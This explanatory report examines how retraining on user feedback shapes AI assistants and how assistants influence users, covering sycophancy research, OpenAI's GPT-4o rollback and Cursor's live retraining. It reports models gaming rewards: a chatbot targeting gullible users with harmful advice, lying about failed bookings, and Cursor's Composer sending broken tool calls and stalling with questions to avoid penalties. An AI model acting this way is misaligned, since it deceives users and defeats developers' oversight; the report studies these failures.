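The label for each part depends on which replies would fully satisfy the original request. If all of those replies have the property the user asks for, the part is a "Fix", because a reply without it would be wrong. If only some of them have it, the part is a "Spec", an optional refinement. Anything unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request is "Null". Suppose Nadia asked for a 500-word application and got 900 words. "Cut it to 500" is a Fix. "Say it the way a tenant would" is a Spec, because many good applications don't sound as if a tenant wrote them. "Also, write a poem for the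 office party" is Null.

The system learns nothing from Null parts. It stores the two useful kinds, Fixes and Specs, in separate adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to an unchanged model. The first adapter learns Fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, and applies them by default. The second learns from Specs. It reads each request and draft reply and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement that seems to apply.

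Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of real users' feedback this way and classed only 19.4 percent as Fixes, which justify a change in default behaviour, 42.9 percent as Specs and 37.7 percent as Null. Separating Fixes from Specs also improved results. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 49.8 before training, 51.1 when Fixes and Specs went through the same adapter, and 53.2 with the full system. Teaching the second adapter when to leave a reply alone mattered even more for following instructions. Without that training, the model's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

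The sorting limits how far one person's taste spreads, which matters when a model learns from many users' interactions. Nadia's preference for tenants' language need not affect the responses the beekeeper gets. The sorting protects less against sycophancy, because the model being trained also does the sorting. If a user "corrects" a true statement and the model already tends to defer, it may class the user's mistake as a Fix and make it a default.

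The researchers also tested two rounds of learning. They trained a model on one half of the tasks, used it on the other half, collected feedback on its new replies and trained it again. Performance improved in both rounds. This is closer to live retraining than a single pass through old logs, but the feedback came from a simulated user, which had no habits to carry over between rounds.

Simulated users also give more helpful feedback than real ones. An AI annotator judged feedback relevant, informative, specific and practical enough to be fully usable in 97.0 percent of the simulated tasks and 50.4 percent of the real ones. Matching the types of task barely narrowed the gap. *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82 percent of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat expressed no explicit feedback and 17 percent were negative. Some people complained when the model had rightly refused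 a request.

Even a clear complaint may be a poor guide to a better answer. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), a stronger model answered requests that had drawn negative feedback, once with the user's feedback and once without it. An automated scorer preferred the answer written with feedback 44 percent of the time when the scoring included that feedback, and 9 percent when it did not. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate how well a model would learn from real ones.

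### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment that tested what a model would learn from training on approval alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

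The experiments used four settings with about 128,000 opening situations. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In another, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. The third setting covered advice on risky choices, and the fourth covered political questions.

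Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence. The booking assistant learned to report bookings it had not made, or to talk people out of travelling. On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

A model predictably learns to give bad advice if every simulated user rewards it. The more important test made only 2 percent of the therapy users susceptible. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent and rewarded good advice. The model learned to tell them apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaving properly with almost everyone else. It still targeted susceptible users when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Such a change would barely affect an average over all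 users.

The obvious safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even at up to 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. It stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking at all. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often barely changed, and in the 2 percent case they were no different from the original model's.

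This could happen with real users if some of them give ratings like the simulated ones. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority plausibly would, because people like agreement, rate replies before they see the consequences and can't see everything an assistant does. They ran no experiments with people, partly for ethical reasons. The study is good evidence that a model trained this way can learn to exploit a weakness in the ratings, but it doesn't measure how common that weakness is.

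In most of the settings, the simulated users were susceptible from the start. In the advice setting, the assistant's messages could also lead a user to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the user's experience then affected later ratings in the same conversation, completing a short feedback loop. The model learned to leave out the risks because users who went ahead gave better ratings. The researchers call the setup unrealistic because they wrote the simulation so that the harmful choice turned out well.

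In a later study with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to earn heart reactions from users of Meta's chatbot as well as high scores for helpfulness and safety. Users left hearts on about 0.1 percent of messages. In a randomised comparison, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more positive and "bubbly", but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, so models trained too hard on hearts kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!"

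This failure is much milder than encouraging drug use, but it has the same cause, a reward signal that measures something slightly different from what the company wants. Real users influenced the model's weights, but the comparison can't show whether a month with the bubbly version changed what people gave hearts to.

### Do people's preferences reward agreement?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies where one is marked as better. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence by scoring the replies in a set of human comparisons on 23 features and estimating how each feature affected which reply people chose. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences conflicted whenever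 the user was wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training would turn such a preference into more sycophancy. Take a question that contains a false belief. Let *p* be the chance that the model agrees with it before training, and let Δ be the average reward for agreeing replies minus the average reward for correcting ones. For weak training of strength β, their result reduces to

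change in agreement ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ

With invented values of β = 0.4, *p* = 0.3 and Δ = 0.5, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. With *p* = 0.02, it rises by only 0.4 points, because there are few agreeing replies to reinforce. If Δ is negative, training makes the model less sycophantic.

Using publicly available reward models, Shapira and colleagues found that agreement scored higher than correction on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions containing a false belief. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of attempts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. So whether preference training makes a model more sycophantic depends on which questions it uses.

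*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct look at human choices. It compares how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6 percentage points in data from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the effect came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

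The exception matters for live feedback. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users with their own questions. The larger difference there fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief are likely to prefer a reply that shares it. Nadia, too, is rating a reply to her own question when she gives a thumbs-up. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rating one's own conversation.

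### When sycophancy appears in training

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They used one test of whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, one of whether it echoes the user's opinions, and one of whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. Higher scores mean more sycophancy:

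| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
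| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest single rise after fine-tuning, from 81.8 to 93.5, came when OLMo 3 was trained on tasks with checkable answers, which don't involve anyone's preferences.

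The 92 percent figure understates how much preference training sometimes mattered, because it compares scores rather than gains. Tülu 3's opinion score rose from 72.1 to 84.8 in fine-tuning and then to 92.0 in preference training, so preference training accounted for 7.2 of the 19.9 points gained, more than a third. In the other cases, it contributed little or none of the gain.

Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated an internal pattern they had linked to sycophancy. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. People's ratings may have shaped those commercial models and, through the text they generated, the open models too. The researchers can't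 trace this indirect influence with their data.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), published the previous month, shows that the answer depends on which behaviour researchers count. The study tested 13 copies of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. It measured the "gap", which is the log-probability of a model's own answer minus that of a wrong one, and the "push", which is how much the gap shrinks when someone suggests the wrong answer. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, the gap is log 8, or about 2.1. A push of 1 would not change the model's answer in that case, but it would if the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.35, because the gap would be only about 0.25.

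Measured this way, models already deferred to claims in the question after pretraining. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger known for being wrong. Later training made models hold their answers more firmly, so they changed them less often even when the claim pushed them no less strongly. A drop in how often models change their answers therefore does not necessarily mean they have become less deferential.

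The models' tendency to give way when a user disagreed had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while every later version dropped them more often. The tendency was present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. When the user also named another answer, the trained models switched on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had first answered correctly.

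The two studies' results seem to conflict on base models, which abandoned many correct answers in the tests by Yang and colleagues. This is probably because those tests used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including justifications and citations, and free-form answers, which base models often garble. In both studies, though, a good deal of sycophancy was in place before preference training began.

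Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect from the preference stage. The share of correct answers that OLMo 3 abandoned under pressure rose from 12 to 32 percent. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model, so the size of the measured effect depends heavily on the test.

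The increase came from half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected reply. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller model to give way under pressure. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35 percent, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced 0.6 percent. The tendency passed from one model to another even though the replies looked neutral and the data contained no examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user.

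That happened without any user having to reward flattery. A GPT model judged which replies were better for most of OLMo 3's remaining pairs and for all of Tülu 3's, so preference training in these two models involved hardly any preferences from their users. The checkpoint studies are strong evidence against preference training being the sole or usual origin of sycophancy, but much weaker evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because those models never trained on them.

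### What fixed datasets leave out

A fixed dataset records people's reactions to an earlier assistant. In the WildChat experiment, that assistant was GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, so Qwen3-8B learned from complaints about another model's replies. Even if a lab retrained on those logs repeatedly, they would never include reactions to the new model's replies. In the retraining equations, the data distribution *D*(θ) stays the same when θ changes, so the design excludes feedback.

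Live retraining, such as Cursor's, removes that restriction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trained models on saved conversations, predicts major gains from letting a deployed model update continually on its own conversations. Such updating would also let any drift in users' tastes feed back into the weights. Experiments on fixed data can't show which effect would be larger.

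Researchers could still learn more from fixed data than they have so far. In the design that trains a separate model on each randomised group's data, one group could use a flattering assistant and the other a blunt one, and both could then rate the same new replies. Apart from chance, any difference between the two models would come from how the assistants had affected the people who used them.

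## What companies have reported from retraining on their users

A company that retrains a live assistant collects users' reactions to its newest version, which a fixed dataset can't contain. OpenAI and Cursor have each described problems that arose when they trained on these reactions. Both accounts are the companies' own and omit the underlying data, so they are better evidence of what the engineers saw than of why it happened.

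### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many small changes to training separately and then combining them in one model. According to OpenAI, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had some reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

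The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

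OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An added signal can do this even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user is wrong about something. The primary signal scores a reply that corrects her 1 point above a reply that agrees, while thumbs ratings favour the agreeing reply by 2 points. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the agreeing reply leads by

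2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1

At *w* = 0.3, the correction still scores 0.1 higher than agreement. At *w* = 0.4, agreement scores 0.2 higher than the correction, and training makes the model more agreeable.

The ratings were only one of the changes. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have helped tip the model towards agreement. Suppose a reply that corrects the user starts with a lead of 0.4 over one that agrees, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.15. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.25, so testing it alone would reveal no problem, but all three together put the agreeing reply ahead by 0.05. To learn what each change contributed, OpenAI could train a model on every combination (eight models for three changes) and compare them. Its post reports no such comparison. OpenAI wrote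 that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and that this "likely" amplified the shift, which is a weaker claim than the common account that blames thumbs-up buttons.

The role of memory is even less certain. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. One plausible explanation is that the new weights made the model more likely to agree, while memory gave it information about what each user would like to hear.

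The update probably strengthened an existing tendency toward sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the checkpoint studies found that much of the sycophancy in other models was present before preference training began.

### Why the A/B test missed it

Before the launch, the update did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later said the decision "was the wrong call".

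OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies and usage patterns as the measures it uses in A/B tests. Training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. If Nadia gives a thumbs-up to praise for her five-year lease, both the training and the test count it as a success. Random assignment lets the test show that the new version caused the extra approval, but not that approval was a good goal. OpenAI's own diagnosis is milder. It says the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

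A/B testing alone can create a feedback loop, even if a company doesn't train on user ratings. Suppose the company builds ten candidate models before each release and ships the one that users like best. If agreeableness and approval both follow a bell curve across the candidates, with a correlation of 0.5, the winner will on average be about 0.77 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical candidate. If each new batch varies around the last winner, five releases add up to nearly four standard deviations. These numbers are invented, and a real company would also reject some candidates for other reasons, but a promise not to train on ratings would not prevent this kind of selection.

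Short tests also end before users have had time to adapt. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect the problem among people who enjoy flattery for a week and then tire of it. It may miss people who get used to flattery, because their satisfaction after six months reflects a taste that the assistant helped to form. Asking Nadia a year later how the lease worked out would be more informative than asking whether she was still satisfied with ChatGPT.

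If OpenAI's assessment is right, the episode shows that users' approval changed an assistant, but it provides much less evidence about the assistant's effect on users. The update was live for less than a week, which is hardly enough time to change people's tastes and then train another model on the result. Earlier versions of ChatGPT may have taught people to reward agreement, but OpenAI published nothing that could be used to test this. It did report that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It described AI and society as having "co-evolved", without trying to separate the assistant's influence from other changes that year.

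### What OpenAI did with feedback afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, try some models on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected people to notice little difference.

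The commitment to block launches is probably the most useful of these, since it lets someone's judgement override good user ratings. Volunteers could help if OpenAI asks them detailed questions, but only counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would repeat the problem with a smaller, more enthusiastic group.

OpenAI did not promise to stop training on user feedback. It had also been using more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT-4o on which ones users preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but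 GPT-4o was a success with users. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned against overusing them. If this account is right, the version that OpenAI restored in April had also been trained on users' preferences, so the rollback removed one update but did not end the practice.

A more recent use of feedback relies less on what pleases people. In May 2026, OpenAI said that its GPT-5.5 Instant model made 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The test conversations come from users' complaints, but the score depends on accuracy, so flattering users doesn't raise it. The test can still miss false answers that users were happy with, because they had no reason to flag them.

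When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be roughly 100,000 people. Some of them complained that the newer GPT-5.2 wasn't on the same wavelength. Their loyalty doesn't show whether GPT-4o had changed what they wanted from an assistant.

### Cursor's live retraining

Cursor's model Composer edits a programmer's files on request. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor retrains it on live use. Software in the editor records how programmers respond to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns the responses into reward signals and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

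The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to retrain. Jackson and colleagues want data this recent because using reactions to older versions would make it more likely that training reinforces a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor uses feedback from real people because people are the hardest part of the setting to simulate. Most of Composer's ability comes from other training, though, and live feedback adjusts a model that can already program. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a model that started as Kimi K2.5, which already had extensive training, and then learned from more code and a large set of simulated coding tasks.

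In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor does not give the baseline rates, the number of users or the length of the test, or say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards, so this test has some of the same weakness as OpenAI's.

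### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the developers wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from live training.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests that Composer sends to other software to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

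Broken calls spread even though Cursor discarded those examples, because training discouraged genuine attempts at tasks the model usually failed. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 30 percent of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Nothing makes broken calls less likely, so their share grows. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task is the better option again.

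The other example was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward kept encouraging questions however rarely the model edited code. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but they have not published the new formula.

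Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each hack becomes something like a bug report. This argument is persuasive for broken tool calls, which leave the programmer with nothing, but less so for flattery, because people who are flattered are often pleased and don't complain.

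Reward hacking can also happen without real users. During Composer 2's simulated training, the model sometimes started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or using the terminal as its only tool. The Cursor Research Team added rewards to correct such behaviors.

### Approval compared with behaviour

A thumbs-up shows what someone thought of a reply on reading it, whereas Cursor's feedback, which usually arrives within an hour, shows whether a programmer kept an edit. Code that doesn't run will probably be discarded, even if the explanation that came with it was appealing. Almost everyone who uses a coding assistant also provides this feedback by keeping or discarding its edits, while few people rate replies.

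Users' behaviour can still mislead. A programmer who has come to trust Composer may stop reading its edits closely and so keep more of them, even if the code is no better. Dissatisfied follow-ups can fall because people have given up complaining. An A/B test deals with part of this problem, because random assignment balances users' existing habits across the groups. But if everyone gradually checks less, both groups change together, and comparing them won't reveal the change.

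Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but this holds only if the assistant doesn't change what users want.

Behavioural signals would not cure sycophancy in a chat assistant. If the assistant praises Nadia's plan and she signs the lease, a measure of whether she acted on the advice would count this as a success, and as stronger evidence than a thumbs-up. Behaviour is a better guide in programming mainly because the output can fail software tests.

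Before release, each new version of Composer also has to pass tests that don't depend on customers' reactions. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. The tasks are fairly realistic, since the median request is only 390 characters long and needs 181 changed lines of code. If Composer comes to work for hours at a time, as Jackson and colleagues expect, people will respond less often but will judge a finished result, so their feedback may become more informative.

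### Whose chats enter training

Company policies describe what may happen to a chat but don't record what did happen. The defaults below for personal accounts come mainly from OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Meta's page on its training data.

| Company | Are chats available for training by default? | How can a user stop this? | What can still enter training? |
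|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro plans | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | A whole conversation, if the user rates a reply in it |
| Anthropic | Yes under its terms, though users see the choice at sign-up | Change the account setting | Rated chats and chats flagged for safety review |
| Google | Yes for adults | Switch off "Keep Activity" or use temporary chats | Up to the last 24 hours of chats, if the user submits feedback |
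| Meta | Yes | No general opt-out for people who use the chatbot | Not applicable |

OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business accounts by default. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Until 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly enabled this, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a selection to continue using Claude. Wheeler calls the new arrangement opt-out, while Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes users as choosing to allow training. Both descriptions have some basis, since the terms permit training unless a user refuses, but Anthropic also asks users to choose. As of July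 2026, users could still control whether their chats were used for training, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team, so these chats could affect what Anthropic detects as harmful more than how Claude answers.

If someone who has opted out of training at OpenAI presses thumbs-down on a response, the company may still train on the entire conversation. These users therefore contribute only the chats they felt strongly enough about to rate, which are an unrepresentative sample of their use. The 13 March 2026 version of OpenAI's data-use page did not mention this exception for ChatGPT users, but the current version does. The practice may be new, or OpenAI may just be describing it more fully.

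Google users also lose features when they opt out. Keep Activity is on by default for anyone aged 18 or over, and turning it off disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps and several other services. People who depend on those connections have a reason to leave the setting on, so Google's pool probably over-represents them. Audio recordings and live video are off by default, but Google treats transcripts of spoken conversations as ordinary chats.

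Meta extended the practice to the European Union in 2025. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train on people's questions to Meta AI as well as on public posts, and offered a right to object to the use of public data. In November 2025, PolitiFact said that people who post publicly and use the chatbot cannot opt out.

### The people who read the chats

Users' messages can influence a model even when someone else judges the replies. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human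 review.

This arrangement makes sense for reducing sycophancy because the person rating the answer isn't the one who asked the question. A contractor has no stake in Nadia's lease and can mark down a reply that praises it. But while replacing the rater removes users' approval from the reward, their changed requests remain in the data. The contractor sees only what Nadia typed, so if months of encouragement have led her to stop asking whether to sign and to ask only for an announcement, the contractor will be judging an announcement.

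Google describes a similar process for Gemini. Reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. At least some of the answers to users' questions therefore come from reviewers. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

OpenAI's contractors don't see usernames, and the company says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the prompts doubted that users know anyone is reading them. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* does state that authorised personnel may access chats to improve models unless the user has opted out, and it warns people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Whether a help page is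 enough notice is partly a legal question in Europe. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the duty to inform users falls on the company that collects the data, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

### What outsiders still cannot see

Outsiders generally can't tell from these companies' policies how often they retrain on chats, though Cursor does give an interval. Meta says only that it adds data on a "rolling, ongoing basis", which could mean every day or every few months.

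The policies also define which chats are eligible for training, but not which ones a company selects. A company might train on a tiny sample of conversations, mostly in English, or only on those that ended in a complaint. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders don't really know what data companies remove or how they clean the rest.

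The hardest thing to find out is how much weight a company gives to users' reactions. OpenAI did not say how much the thumbs ratings counted in the GPT-4o update, or what its primary reward signal measured. In the invented example above, ratings push the model towards agreement only if they carry more than a third of the weight, so knowing that a company trains on ratings isn't enough to tell whether they make its assistant more sycophantic. An outside researcher could test each release for sycophancy, but couldn't tell how much of it came from users' reactions without knowing the reward weights and what else had changed.

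## Controlled experiments on how assistants change people

Companies' reports mainly show how users' reactions changed an assistant. To measure the opposite effect, *b*, researchers decide at random how an assistant behaves and then compare the people who used it. Most of these experiments keep the model fixed, so they measure one link and not the loop. They also vary widely in how long people used the system:

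| What people did | Time with the system | Could the system change in response to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether faces looked happy or sad | 300 trials | No |
| Discussed a personal conflict | Eight rounds of chat | Only within the conversation |
| Repaired faulty code | 10 to 15 minutes with each of two chatbots | Only within the conversation |
| Asked for relationship advice | Five daily sessions of 15 to 20 minutes | Yes, through memory, in one of three groups |
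| Chatted with an AI companion | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Possibly, but the trial did not isolate this |

### How a small bias grew

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closest to running a full loop in a laboratory. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time.

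The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65.3 percent of 300 new sets, although only half of them were more sad. Its bias was about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the answers it was trained on.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. They had judged only 63 percent of the sets correctly. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every set, a bias of 50 points. The faces carried no information about the labels, so the more common label was always the best prediction. When they used labels that were 97 percent accurate and had the same 3-point tilt toward "more sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

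In the last step, 50 new people first judged sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same set and could then change their own. They switched in 32.7 percent of the cases where the network disagreed with them. The share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, rose from 50.7 percent in the first 50 trials to 61.4 percent in the last 50.

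These figures give a rough estimate of the loop gain. The network multiplied the bias by about 5, and by the last 50 trials the new people had taken on about three quarters of the network's bias, which makes the gain about 3.7. It is about 2 if we use the average share over all 300 trials. With the accurate labels, the network passed the bias on without enlarging it. If people had taken on the same share of that smaller bias, the gain would have been below one and the bias would have died out. So the noise in people's answers could determine whether the bias in a loop like this grows or fades.

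The experiment tested only part of the loop, though. People's answers changed the network, and the network then changed a different group of people, but Glickman and Sharot did not retrain it on the second group's answers. The estimated gain therefore describes one pass from people to network and back to people, and it would have to fall eventually if the loop continued, because the bias can't exceed 50 points. The bias might also wear off by itself. In the first group, which never saw the network, it shrank from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to 1.9 points in the later ones. The researchers did not test how long the second group stayed biased.

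### Learning from a program and learning from people

Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with 50 more people to see whether people would pass on the bias in the same way. Each studied 100 of the first group's answers and judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, about as often as the first group. When another 50 people saw these answers, their own rate of "more sad" answers barely changed, from 50.6 to 51.5 percent.

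This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the network's answers had a 15-point bias and the people's answers had only 5. Two more groups of 50 help to separate the two effects. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and by the end 55.3 percent of its first answers were "more sad". The other group saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI, and reached 54.6 percent. Both figures are well below the 61.4 percent for people who saw the network's answers and knew their source. The larger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI both seem to have contributed to that higher figure.

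The label had a particularly strong effect on whether people gave way. They gave way in 31.8 percent of disagreements with a person they believed was an AI, and in 16.8 percent of disagreements with an AI they believed was a person.

The same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They gave each estimate before seeing a program's, so they couldn't copy it. With a program that was always right, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With a program that overestimated by about 25 points, their estimates drifted upward by about 2 points. Both effects grew with practice. In longer versions with 50 people each, errors fell by 3.6 points with the accurate program, and the bias reached 5.0 points with the biased one. The programs followed fixed rules and did not learn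 from the participants.

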